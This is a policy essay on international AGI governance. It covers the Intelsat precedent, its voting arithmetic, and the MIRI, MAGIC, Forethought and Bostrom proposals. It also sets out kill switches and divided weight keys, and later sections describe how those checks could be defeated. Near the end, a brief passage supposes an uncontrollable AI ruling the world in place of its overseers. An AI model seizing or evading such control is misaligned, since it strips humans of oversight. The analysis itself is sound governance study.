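Scher and colleagues would restrict the research itself. They write that this is normally a bad idea, but see no other way to keep the limit effective without monitoring home computers. The restrictions would cover better methods of training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. The technical body would decide which of these topics to forbid and which to allow under supervision. Nobody could publish, fund or teach forbidden research. Work on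 a specific use, such as medical diagnosis or robots for particular tasks, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities.

That line would be difficult to draw. The transformer began as a way to improve machine translation, which looked like a specific use. Epoch AI thinks much of the recent progress may have come from better training data rather than cleverer algorithms. If so, the authority would have to supervise how people select and clean text, which is routine work in much of the software industry.

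To enforce the restrictions, each member would need a domestic agency with power to punish violators. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where former AI researchers worked and place auditors in some organisations. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom only hundreds are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI.

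Two large states could follow a few hundred people, or even 5,000. Since 1946, American law has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, and in the 1990s Western governments helped pay Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. But those scientists needed rare materials and large plants to build a bomb. The drafters accept that a few people with ordinary computers might develop a new approach to AI that needs far less computing, and that intelligence agencies could miss them. They rely partly on informers, whom members would have to protect from retaliation and offer asylum. They expect most researchers to obey the law, which would deprive a secret project of colleagues and published results to build on.

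## Intelsat and the proposal to copy it for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested voting rules and a division of profits, both of which the MAGIC plan lacked. He works at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He based his proposal on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Intelsat's members voted in proportion to what they paid, which at first gave the United States a majority.

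### Why the United States shared its satellites

In the summer of 1960 AT&T, which handled almost all international telephone calls from the United States, told regulators that it planned a satellite network. It wanted to use satellites at medium altitude, which need more expensive ground stations than satellites that stay above one spot on the Earth. Most of the traffic was between America and Europe, so AT&T had little reason to serve anyone else. The American government wanted a network that also reached poor countries, because it hoped to keep them from becoming communist. It also wanted a quick victory in space, and in April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first man in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how to get one. In May he announced the global satellite system in the same speech as the plan to land on the Moon.

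This account comes from Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar. In 1962 Congress passed a law to create the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a company that would build the system with other countries. Telephone companies and the public each owned half of it, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

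American officials decided to keep the UN and the developing countries out of the talks because they feared that the Soviet Union would stall and that developing countries would insist on one vote per country. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system, but they did not have the technology. The Americans brought in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to Europe. Governments signed the agreements in August 1964, two years after the American law. They moved quickly partly because these agreements were interim, and the Europeans expected to bargain from a stronger position over the permanent ones.

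### How the votes followed the money

Under the *Agreement establishing interim arrangements for the System* (1964), the members owned the satellites jointly. Each member's quota set its share of the property, the votes and the estimated $200 million cost. Governments based the quotas on forecasts of telephone traffic, including long domestic calls such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American share.

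Forethought says that the United States initially had 60.1 per cent of the votes in Intelsat and could never fall below 50.5 per cent. These figures are slightly inconsistent. New members could take up to 17 per cent of the votes, reducing every existing member's share in proportion, so the American share could have fallen from 60.1 to 49.9 per cent. A minimum of 50.5 per cent implies a starting share of almost 61 per cent.

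The governing committee was supposed to seek unanimity and otherwise decide by majority, which the Americans had on their own. But on fourteen matters, including budgets, contracts, launches and the type of satellite, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5. If the Americans had 61 of the 100 votes, a decision needed 73.5. The other members had 39 between them, so they could decide nothing without the Americans, and they could block a decision only by withholding more than 26.5 votes. The Europeans had about 30, so they could block a decision if they voted together.

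They could not do this indefinitely on the most urgent matters. If the committee had not agreed after sixty days on a satellite, budget, contract or launch for the first global network, the margin fell to 8.5. Canada, Japan and Australia had exactly 8.5 votes between them. The United States could therefore go ahead without Europe, but still needed some of its allies. In practice, the committee made most decisions unanimously.

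Comsat managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. The first went up in April 1965, and by 1969 the network covered every continent, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. The organisation was responsible only for the satellites and the equipment that controlled them. Countries owned their ground stations, but the committee had to approve each one before it could connect. A member could leave on three months' notice if it paid what it owed.

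### How the Americans lost their majority

The interim agreement required the committee to report on permanent arrangements by the beginning of 1969 and the United States to call a conference about them. Everyone had expected the American lead to shrink, so the Americans had tried to make the interim period as long as possible. Governments negotiated from 1969 to 1971, and the new agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American share of the votes at 40 per cent, however much the United States used the satellites. Comsat also had to hand over management of the system by 1979.

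The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) tied each member's investment to its use of the system and created an assembly in which every government had one vote. Matters of substance needed a two-thirds majority. The assembly could amend the treaty, but it could only make recommendations on general policy, which went to the bodies that ran the satellites, and on members' plans to build separate satellites.

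Intelsat had no effective way to stop competitors. The Soviet Union set up a small rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intelsat then faced competition from domestic satellite systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. It had to charge every country the same rates, so when competition forced prices down in rich countries, poor countries paid less too. Rich members lost interest in supporting the system, and after the Cold War the United States no longer needed it to win over poor countries. Intelsat was privatised in 2001.

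Intelsat's history shows that governments can quickly set up a jointly owned project for a strategically important technology, but it gives much less evidence about whether they could keep a monopoly. Intelsat had almost no rivals for over a decade because Europe lacked the technology and the American government controlled the rockets. Other countries built and launched their own satellites once they were able to. A project that has to be the world's only AGI developer would need the power to forbid rival projects, which Intelsat never had.

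MacAskill and Hadshar discuss several other differences. AGI would matter far more to armies than communications satellites did, so the United States might be less willing to share it. Private companies lead AGI development, whereas governments did much of the early work on satellites. On the other hand, the United States now depends on its allies for chips and the machines that make them, so those allies could bargain harder than the Europeans did in 1964.

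Timing may be the most important difference. The United States was willing to give up influence later because it cared most about the early decisions, such as the type of satellite. Forethought acknowledges that a similar bargain may not work for AGI if American dominance increases. A country that controlled the first AGI might see its lead grow every year, and would then have little reason to accept the equivalent of a 40 per cent cap.

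### The terms of Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill set out his design, with a draft treaty in plain English, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls it work in progress and does not plan to take it further. He has also become less sure that an international project is desirable, partly because he now thinks it more likely that companies will make AI safe for ordinary commercial reasons. His definition of AGI is stricter than many others because it also requires AI to do the work more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

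The project would have nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important suppliers to the chip industry. Taiwan is a more important supplier than any of them, but MacAskill leaves it out to make it easier for China to join. China and Taiwan could both join later as ordinary members, with Taiwan using the name Chinese Taipei, as it does at the World Trade Organization. He admits that this small group would be unfair to most of the world, but doubts that the United States would accept much less control.

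Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations without the project's approval. This limit is a thousand times the one suggested for MAGIC and in MIRI's draft treaty. The project would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. He wants the project to be so far ahead that it could slow down, or stop for months, when the work became dangerous.

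The shares would be divided as follows.

| Holder | Share of the equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52 per cent |
| The other eight founders together | 15 per cent |
| Countries in good standing | 10 per cent, half of it divided equally and half by population |
| Other countries, companies and individuals | 23 per cent, sold in stages |

Founders would invest in proportion to their shares. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade, and the American share would be at least $520 billion.

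A country could be in good standing without joining if it showed that it had not trained models above the limit without permission, and if it had not attacked the members, including by hacking. In return it would receive a share of the profits, cheap but restricted access to the project's models and the right to trade in AI products. The members would also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that lost its good standing would be shut out of all AI-related trade. Like MIRI's draft, the plan would apply a limit to countries that never accepted it, but it would punish them with a trade ban instead of air strikes.

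If every country qualified for a share of the 10 per cent, India, with nearly 18 per cent of the world's people, would receive only about 0.9 per cent of the equity. A country would need more than 1 per cent of the investment to have a representative on the project's board.

Forethought's draft treaty is interim, like the 1964 Intelsat agreement. Governments would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of the first AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner, and a committee of experts could decide when AGI had arrived. The draft has no rule for what happens if governments miss the deadline. MacAskill wants to avoid settling the long-term government of AGI too early. This concern is more serious because Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) raises the possibility that the first AGI project could become a de facto world government.

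### What the United States could decide alone

Most decisions would need a simple majority of the votes, which the United States would always have by design. MacAskill hopes the world would get most of the benefits of an international project if other countries had real influence over a few important decisions and the Americans could make the rest quickly.

The major decisions listed in the draft treaty would require two-thirds of the votes. They include choosing the company that builds AGI, setting limits on the values it is trained to follow, deciding when to deploy a model and when to publish its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), judging whether a country is in good standing, enforcing the rules and amending the treaty. Members would also need two-thirds to adopt a policy on the safety measures the project must take as its models become more capable.

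The list of major decisions omits two important powers of the project, which may change the limit of 10²⁷ operations and approve or refuse members' own training runs above it. On a literal reading, the United States could lower the limit on its own, then approve an American company's run and refuse a German one. The allies could vote against deploying a dangerous model, but unless the safety policy said otherwise, the United States could decide on its own to train it.

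The other shareholders would have at most 48 per cent of the votes, well short of two-thirds, so they could not outvote the United States on anything. The United States could block any amendment and any attempt to enforce the rules against itself. Baruch wanted to deny the great powers this protection in 1946, although under this proposal only one country would have it.

Whether the others could block the United States depends on who buys the shares on sale, because companies and individuals would receive profits but no votes. Forethought does not specify whether their shares would count towards the total used to calculate the two-thirds threshold. The next table shows why this matters. It assumes that the 10 per cent reserved for countries in good standing carries votes.

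| Who buys the 23 per cent | Votes in the total | American share | Extra votes the United States needs for two-thirds | Votes needed to block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries buy all of it | 100 | 52 per cent | 14.7 | More than 33.3 of the other 48 |
| Countries and companies buy half each, and company shares do not count | 88.5 | 58.8 per cent | 7 | More than 29.5 of the other 36.5 |
| Companies buy all of it, and their shares do not count | 77 | 67.5 per cent | None | Nobody can block it |
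| Companies buy all of it, and their shares count | 100 | 52 per cent | 14.7 | More than 10.3 of the other 25 |

If countries bought all 23 points for sale, the nine founders would have 67 votes, just over two-thirds. Together they could pass any major decision, even if every other country voted against it. If companies' shares did not count, the United States could pass any major decision alone as long as countries had bought no more than one of the 23 points. That would be the case before the sales, and also if companies bought all the points.

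The allies would have less influence if the reserved shares carry no votes. This is a plausible reading, because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit that only members receive. If neither these shares nor the companies' shares counted, the United States alone would have two-thirds of the votes until countries had bought more than 11 of the 23 points.

MacAskill's summary of the plan contains a second rule that would prevent this. A major decision would also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The United States would have to persuade five others, and any four founders could block the decision, however small their shares. This is the only voting safeguard that does not depend on how many shares each country buys, but the draft treaty leaves it out and mentions only two-thirds of the votes. Even this rule would not protect countries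 outside the nine, so Brazil, India and France could all object to a deployment and be outvoted.

The 1964 interim rules avoided most of these problems by setting the required votes at the largest member's share plus 12.5. The United States, as the largest member, always needed 12.5 votes from other members, even when shares changed hands. A similar rule would suit Intelsat for AGI better than a fixed fraction, because it would not matter which shares were counted in the total.

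### Kill switches and divided weights

Votes give members little protection if the host country can ignore them. MacAskill worries that the United States might take over the data centres once they had produced AGI, so he adds physical checks. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down.

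The project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless six of the nine agreed. MacAskill suggests a method such as Shamir's Secret Sharing, which Adi Shamir invented in 1979. Suppose three countries want to protect the number 7 so that any two of them can recover it. They pick a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and each country keeps one of the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two countries can use their points to find the line and the 7, but one country can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. For a rule of six out of nine, the countries would use a curve that takes six points to determine, and the secret would be the key that unlocks the model.

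The eight other founders would have enough pieces to unlock the model without the United States, and half the computers would be on their soil. The divided key would therefore give the allies a power they would not have in any vote. But encryption protects a model best in storage. Computers normally have to decrypt the weights to run a model, so troops who seized an American data centre while it was running the model might be able to copy them. The kill switch is meant for that situation, and it would have to work against a government that controlled the building.

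Forethought does not make clear whether one founding country could shut down the whole project alone. If it could, New Zealand, for example, could stop a trillion-dollar project over a trade dispute. MacAskill thinks the United States might reject the shutdown switches, and suggests a milder version in which each founding country owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

### A monopoly on AI that does AI research

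MacAskill also proposes a narrower remit in Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*. He argues that existing plans, including his own, would ban useful systems along with dangerous ones. He most fears AI that can do AI research. He expects that once AI can fully automate this research, progress will become extremely fast, people will have little time to respond, and a small lead could become decisive.

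He therefore suggests that the project should have a monopoly only on training runs that exceed the compute threshold and aim to produce AI that can meaningfully automate AI research or chip design, or create something potentially catastrophic such as an engineered germ. A company could train a huge model to screen for cancer or forecast political events without joining the project.

Governments could enforce this in two ways. They could require a licence for every training run above the threshold, and grant licences to trusted companies that accepted supervision and promised not to improve AI's ability to do research. Or they could let companies train what they liked and punish any that produced a forbidden system. MacAskill thinks licensing is more restrictive and punishment riskier. The draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI contains a form of licensing. Members may use more than 10²⁷ operations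 to train a model if they get approval and inspectors can verify that the model will not automate AI research.

He thinks the rule would be enforceable even if nobody could define the forbidden abilities exactly, since governments punish financial fraud without a complete definition of it. Only a handful of companies could afford runs of this size, so inspectors could work inside each one and test models during training. The companies would still have plenty of profitable things to build, and their managers could go to prison for breaking the rules.

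The comparison with fraud is weaker than it looks because fraud usually involves a lie, whereas a forbidden model may come from the same work as a permitted one. A model that writes good software for banks can also write the code for machine-learning experiments. One reader of the proposal similarly asked how anyone would draw a clear line around AI that does AI research. MacAskill himself acknowledges that the rules might miss a dangerous ability, and that outsiders might give a permitted model a forbidden ability with some extra training.

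A plain compute threshold, like the 1946 plan's rule against national uranium mines, spares inspectors any argument about purpose, because they only need to count operations. A narrower remit based on what a model is for would leave companies freer, but inspectors would have to judge each model's purpose and look more closely at each company's data, tests and research plans. Better methods would still be a problem, since anyone could use them to train a research model below the threshold.

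MacAskill also wants governments to encourage helpful AI, such as systems that forecast events, analyse policies or find agreements that benefit both sides of a dispute. Governments could offer subsidies and prizes for these systems, or promise in advance to buy them. He would like countries to have such "artificial wisdom" before they face more dangerous systems. Countries outside the project could have these tools too, which would give them less reason to race, and some of the tools would benefit everyone even if a rival had them.

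### Bostrom's alternative without a monopoly

Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes a way to share AGI internationally without any new international authority. Companies would develop AGI under the laws of their home country, probably the United States, and people and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. Bostrom regards the present situation as a partial version of this model. He does not strongly endorse the model, but wants people to compare it with the alternatives.

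The model works with one AGI company or with several. In his example of a single company, foreign governments and their citizens could buy shares, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. Some shares would carry one vote and others ten or a thousand, and those with more votes might be reserved for people from countries that accept common rules on AI. The American government could still ban unsafe products or stop the company's research, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special confiscatory taxes or force foreigners to sell.

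Bostrom relies on property rights because courts and investors already understand them, whereas a new treaty organisation would be untested and could take years to set up. Rich and powerful people in many countries would own shares, which would give them a personal reason to oppose a seizure. Private investors could supply the money that governments would have to provide for an Intelsat for AGI.

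Bostrom also argues that open investment would be fairer than a purely American government project. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. If Americans, who are 4.2 per cent of the world's people, shared a project equally and nobody else had a share, the coefficient would be 1 minus 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for the world's shareholdings is between 0.90 and 0.92. The gap is small, even though he compares open investment with the most exclusive alternative. MacAskill's plan would reserve shares for countries too poor to buy any, whereas Bostrom's would leave helping them to taxes and charity.

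Foreigners could own more of Bostrom's company than of MacAskill's project, where the American share is fixed at 52 per cent, but they would have no formal power over the American government. If the founders' rule applied, four founding members could stop Intelsat for AGI from deploying a model. In Bostrom's scheme, foreign governments could vote their shares, regulate the company's products in their own countries or put pressure on Washington. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, as discussed on the forum LessWrong, he describes a dual veto, in which the company and the host government must both approve a step. This adds a check that a government project would not have, but both veto holders could be American.

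Bostrom borrows some physical safeguards to make the promises to investors more credible. The company could put data centres abroad, and several countries could hold keys for signing regular messages to the American data centres. The computers there would keep running only while enough messages arrived, so stopping them would take a large enough group of countries. This is more precise than MacAskill's kill switch, and Intelsat for AGI could adopt it.

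Critics doubt that governments would keep these promises, since a government that believed AGI would decide the next war might seize the company whatever it had told investors. *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique*, an October 2025 summary of the debate, notes that China limits foreign investment and controls its companies closely, and that even the United States may be unable to make a believable commitment. Bostrom answers that investors still lend heavily to the American government, which suggests they expect it to keep its word. But repaying debt is a much easier promise to keep than leaving an AGI company alone.

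The computer engineer Wei Dai objects on moral grounds that Bostrom's model would make it respectable for founders and early investors to collect enormous rewards for increasing the risk to everyone. Dai turned down a chance to invest in the AI company Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion because he did not want to encourage another AI laboratory. Bostrom replies that the founders and investors acted under the existing rules and that confiscating their gains afterwards would be wrong, although governments could tax very large fortunes more heavily.

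Bostrom's model would also do little to stop a race. Owning shares in an American company might make a rival somewhat less anxious about falling behind, but he accepts that this is not currently enough to make a rival give up its own project. He says that if people decided that having more than one project was unsafe, governments could license a single company and ban all other projects. That ban would need the same agreement among governments as MacAskill's. Bostrom suspects that governments willing to close their own projects for an international one might do the same for a company with foreign shareholders, but he concedes that China might find it easier to defer to a joint organisation than to an American corporation.

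## Does a narrow remit prevent tyranny?

Euratom, the weapons inspectors in Iraq and MacAskill's proposed AGI project each cover a single subject, but some are much more dangerous than others. The table compares ten authorities by what each alone may do or forbid, how it enforces its decisions, who has the final say on its remit, and how its members can stop it or leave.

| Authority | What it alone may do or forbid | Enforcement | Last word on the remit | How members can stop it or leave |
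|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Development Authority, in Baruch's version | Controls uranium, makes bomb material, studies explosives | Inspectors, and punishment without a veto | Left open in 1946 | No legal veto, but a host could seize the plants on its soil |
| European Coal and Steel Community | Sets quotas and price limits, fines companies | Fines that national officials had to collect | The Community's Court | Ministers could refuse quotas |
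| Euratom | Owns safeguarded material on paper, signs supply contracts | Inspectors, with court orders for entry | The European Court of Justice | Members may leave, as Britain did |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Inspects, but forbids almost nothing itself | Reports to the Security Council | Each state, through the agreements it signs | Three months' notice to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
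| Special Commission in Iraq | Searched for banned weapons and supervised their destruction | Sanctions and bombing by other states | The Security Council | Iraq had no veto and no exit |
| Bostrom's minimal singleton | Forbids whatever could devastate civilisation | Superior force, and surveillance if needed | The agency itself | Nobody can |
| MAGIC | Alone develops advanced AI | Orders to cloud companies, chip export bans | Not settled | No voting rules proposed |
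| MIRI's draft treaty | Forbids large training runs and some research | Inspectors, chip controls, strikes by members | The United States and China jointly | Either of the two can veto; leavers must first give up large clusters |
| Intelsat, 1964 | Ran the satellites, but could not forbid rivals | Could refuse to connect a ground station | Member governments, by treaty | Three months' notice |
| Intelsat for AGI | Builds AGI, approves others' largest training runs | A ban on AI-related trade | Mostly the United States, by its majority | Founders may be able to block major decisions |

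Only the two European bodies answer to a court that can routinely strike down their decisions. The AI proposals either give final authority to one or two governments or leave undecided who should have it.

### Four meanings of "limited"

People who call an authority limited may mean that it has few purposes, weak means of enforcement, little reach into private life, or little total power. Total power is what the authority could do if its leaders ignored the charter. A narrow remit guarantees only that the purposes are few. An army has one main purpose, yet it is often the body best able to overthrow the government. A tax office also has one purpose, but it reaches into private life by recording what everyone earns.

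Several of the ten had strong enforcement powers within a narrow subject. National officials had to collect the European Coal and Steel Community's fines without asking whether a fine was justified. A judge must decide within three days whether to order that Euratom's inspectors be admitted. Even Intelsat, which only ran satellites, could keep a country off the network by refusing to approve its ground station. MIRI's draft covers only superintelligence, but its clause on "Protective Actions" would allow members to bomb a country that had never signed.

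Other clauses reach far into people's lives. The Security Council let its commission inspect any place it chose in Iraq, including universities. Enforcing Bostrom's example of a single rule against making a deadly germ would require cameras on everyone. On a much smaller scale, the International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol lets inspectors take swabs at many places besides declared nuclear plants.

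Total power is the hardest to judge from a charter. The Atomic Development Authority would have had only token guards, but nobody else could legally have studied atomic explosives. Without an army, its scientists could not have used this knowledge to rule anyone. MAGIC would have a similar monopoly, but over a technology that might itself work as an army. If advanced AI proved decisive in war, the consortium could become stronger than all its members without any change to its charter. Under Intelsat for AGI, the American share of 52 per cent would put most of this strength at the US government's disposal.

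An authority that is more limited in one way may have to be less limited in another. The consultants of 1946 gave their Authority ownership of the mines so that it would need fewer inspectors travelling the world. MIRI's draft would create no laboratory that could dominate everyone, but it would forbid people to teach certain research and would track where AI researchers work. MAGIC would leave most outside researchers alone but put the strongest AI in one place.

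### Hayek's authority that can say no

The economist Friedrich Hayek feared that governments that plan the economy end up controlling people's lives. But in the last chapter of *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he supported an international authority strong enough to enforce rules on states. He thought peace would not last if governments regained complete freedom in economic matters after the war, because they would use it to harm their neighbours.

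Hayek wanted the authority's powers to be "mainly of a negative kind". It could say no to a harmful restriction, but could not tell a country how to use its resources. He thought governments had not learned to plan intelligently even at home. He also wanted the authority to stay out of business so that it could judge fairly between competing economic interests. He argued that many people opposed an international power because they assumed it would need all the powers of a modern state, but that a federation could give it a few defined powers and leave the rest with its members.

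Hayek thought the authority had to be under the rule of law as well as limited to a short list of powers. It had to enforce the same rules every time and be unable to use its strength for anything else. He accepted that this would sometimes stop it from doing good, because he thought nobody can prevent the abuse of power without also preventing some desirable uses of it.

By this standard, the Atomic Development Authority was the wrong kind of body, because it would have chosen which deposits to mine and which countries received the large plants, and it would have sold electricity. Its designers had considered something closer to Hayek's authority, a ban backed by inspectors, but decided that cheating would be too easy. Hayek was thinking mostly of trade restrictions, which governments announce. An authority that forbids something people can hide has to search for it, and the search may be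 more intrusive than a modest amount of economic planning.

The distinction between forbidding and directing also weakens once the authority can grant exceptions. Suppose a German company and a Brazilian one each want to train a model to discover drugs, and both runs fall in the range where MIRI's draft requires approval. If officials approve the German run and refuse the Brazilian one, they have forbidden only one run, but they have also decided which country will have the industry. Hayek would answer that officials must apply general rules. A compute threshold comes close to such a rule, but someone has to keep lowering it, and the technical body under MIRI's draft would also choose which research topics to forbid. MacAskill's narrower ban on AI that does AI research would give officials more discretion than a threshold does, and discretion is what Hayek most wanted to avoid.

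Hayek also warned that the measures needed to make war impossible might be worse than war, and he was content to reduce the friction that leads to it. This is a good argument against watching everyone all the time, but he published it the year before Hiroshima. People who believe that a single engineered germ could kill billions will want more than a reduction in friction, and they would have to explain why the authority they propose would not do the harm Hayek feared.

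### How an AGI project could become a world government

MacAskill and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) that the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice, even if nobody gave it that role. They describe the note as work in progress that they do not plan to continue, and they hold its recommendations weakly.

Their argument starts with whom the AI obeys. The builders have to train it to follow some set of principles, often called a constitution. The most obvious arrangement is to give the project's board the last word when the constitution is unclear or needs changing. The board would then control the AGI and the later systems the AGI helped build.

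They then suppose a large intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so quickly that AGI soon leads to superintelligence, while everyone outside the project still has much weaker systems. The project might be able to automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, raise an army very quickly, sabotage any rival and disarm other countries without bloodshed. Unless other governments acted fast, it could dominate the world and then choose whether to give power back.

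This argument does not depend on how broad the charter is. A project allowed to do only AI research would acquire the same abilities as one with a wider remit, and would do so through that research.

The argument depends on the intelligence explosion being fast, long-lasting and concentrated in one project. If progress is slow, competitors catch up. If it stops early, the project ends up with only somewhat better models. If the project still needs chips or machines from outside, its suppliers can refuse to deliver. In any of these cases, the project would be a rich organisation in a world of armed states, and its charter could restrain it about as well as treaties restrain other organisations. Forethought calls an intelligence explosion "fairly likely" but does not know how fast or concentrated it would be. MacAskill and Hadshar claim only that the evidence cannot rule out an extreme one.

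The argument also assumes that the AI does what the board wants. If nobody can control the AI, then the AI, rather than the board, might rule the world, and the members' votes will not help them. The builders could also train the AI to refuse any order outside the treaty, such as an order from the board to disable a foreign air force. A narrow remit would then physically limit what the project could do. For this to work, the training would have to be reliable and the board would have to be unable to retrain the AI. Somebody would also have to be able to correct mistakes in the treaty, and whoever could do that could widen the remit.

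MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company's project would be the easiest to stop from outside, because the company's own government is much stronger and can take it over. Other countries might check a national project by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment until they got access to the model. A group of governments would be harder to check, since it would have more military strength, might control the whole chip supply chain and would face fewer hostile countries. MacAskill and Hadshar still prefer the group because its members could oppose any one of them that turned authoritarian. A multinational project is therefore safer only if its internal checks work, since the external ones are weaker.

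They would limit membership to democracies, partly because the United States would not give up enough power for a global democracy. They point out that going from one ruler to a hundred million voters multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten more. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project.

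The arithmetic is a reasonable measure of how varied the rulers' values would be, but it means less to the billions of people without a vote, who would live under a world government they had not chosen. The survey asked people about their own country, and someone who wants a strong leader at home may still not want a foreign one. MacAskill and Hadshar recommend giving outsiders large benefits and credible promises that the project will respect their sovereignty. But if the project became as powerful as the two writers fear, nobody could make it keep those promises.

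They also suggest fixing each country's share of the votes in advance. After AGI, a country could take control under one person, one vote by multiplying its population with digital citizens or artificial wombs. They admit that fixed shares could eventually become badly out of line with countries' populations.

### Deudney's mutual restraint

*Bounding Power* (2007), by the political scientist Daniel Deudney, offers a different way to avoid tyranny. Deudney sees danger in both anarchy, in which nobody can stop states from fighting, and hierarchy, in which a ruler can stop everyone and may abuse that power. He coined the term "negarchy" for a third arrangement, in which the members restrain one another. His historical example, in *The Philadelphian system* (1995), is the American union between 1787 and 1861.

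Deudney explained how this applies to nuclear weapons in an interview, *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* (2016). Nuclear weapons have made anarchy too dangerous, but they have also blocked the usual ways of leaving it. States used to form when one group conquered its neighbours, or when several groups united against an outsider. Nuclear powers can destroy one another much more easily than they can conquer one another, and the world has no outside enemy. He therefore wants a world government without a world state, made up of increasingly binding mutual restraints, with fewer weapons, which would take longer to use.

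The interviewer describes one way to do this from *Bounding Power*, in which a global agency would hold part of the nuclear launch codes and release it only under agreed conditions. The agency could block a country's launch but could not launch anything itself. Its power would be negative, as Hayek wanted, and its staff would not need to inspect anyone's home.

The American example is less reassuring. The union kept the peace among its members for over seventy years, but then eleven states left, and the civil war that followed killed more than 600,000 people. The limits on the federal government had also protected slavery in the states that allowed it. Governments that restrain one another do not necessarily protect people from their own government, and Hayek had wanted his international rule of law to provide that protection as well.

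Campbell Craig, a historian of the nuclear age, doubts that Deudney's system could stay free of hierarchy. He argues in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* that it would have to disarm every nuclear power and make sure that none secretly rearmed. Nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide, and a single hidden arsenal could threaten every country that had disarmed. Craig expects that preventing this would require something like a state's powers, and he concludes that only a world state with a monopoly of war-making weapons would solve the problem. Inoguchi (2008), reviewing *Bounding Power*, similarly asks how the world could reach Deudney's goal without much violence or too rigid a hierarchy.

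Craig is right that the searches would be intrusive, but a body can have sweeping rights to search without having the strength to rule. The Atomic Development Authority would have relied on its members' armies, so it could have oppressed or disarmed a great power only with the other great powers' help. Deudney accepts this limit because each restraint makes war less likely even if some danger remains, while Craig rejects it because he wants a permanent guarantee. The case for a world state therefore depends heavily on how much nuclear risk people are willing to accept.

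Restraints can also decay. In *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, Deudney (2024) writes that arms control has been unravelling since about the start of the century, and that the United States has withdrawn from several landmark treaties. He blames governments for not persisting with arms control, rather than arms control itself. He also reports that some people who want radical nuclear reform reject a world state because they fear an "oppressive world totalitarian despotism".

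Deudney's theory rests on his view that nobody on Earth is likely to become strong enough to conquer everyone else, and advanced AI might change that. MacAskill and Hadshar describe an AI project that could do this by disarming other countries without a war. If they are right, members of an AI consortium could restrain one another only until the project succeeded. If the intelligence explosion is slower or more widely shared than they fear, Deudney's arrangement could suit AI quite well, because several governments would keep enough strength to resist.

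### What defeats each safeguard

The proposals add several safeguards that do not depend on the remit. The most familiar is a national veto. It protects only the countries that have one, so under MIRI's draft the United States and China could together impose a rule that every other member opposed. A veto can also prolong a harsh measure. For example, any permanent member of the Security Council could block the lifting of sanctions on Iraq. A treaty can avoid this by making measures lapse unless the members renew them, as MIRI's draft does with emergency changes to the compute threshold. A veto can then end a harsh measure by blocking its renewal. It still fails if a powerful member or the authority's own staff can go ahead without permission.

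Divided keys are harder to ignore, because the weapon or the model will not work until enough holders cooperate. Under MacAskill's plan, any six of the nine founding countries could unlock the model, so any four could block its use. In general, if any *k* of *n* countries can unlock the model, misuse takes *k* countries and blocking it takes *n* − *k* + 1. The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so raising the requirement from six to eight would make a conspiracy harder but would let any two countries stop the whole project.

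Holders of pieces of the key can also conspire or give in to pressure, and allies that rely on the United States for their defence might hand over their pieces if Washington insisted. Thieves can copy a model while it is running. The key protects only the existing model, so a government with the chips and the researchers could train a new one. Launch codes have a similar weakness, since a country that has the warhead and the engineers who built it could eventually replace the lock.

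A kill switch has to work against whoever controls the building. Soldiers could cut the connection before anyone pressed the switch, or move a copy of the model elsewhere. In Bostrom's version, the computers stop unless they keep receiving signed messages from abroad, which solves the first problem but not the second. Members may also become unwilling to use the switch as the project grows more powerful, which would make the threat of a shutdown less believable. Shutting down an experimental model does little harm, but once hospitals, banks and power grids depend on the project's systems, a shutdown would hurt the country that ordered it as much as anyone.

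The 1946 plan relied mainly on spreading the sites among several countries for protection, and assumed at least a year's warning after a seizure. With AI, the warning would be much shorter. A nuclear plant contains only its own machines and stock, but every data centre that runs a model needs the complete weights. Spreading the data centres therefore limits how much computing power one host country can seize, but gives thieves more places to steal the model. The safeguard works better while the model is still being trained and the host country lacks computing power.

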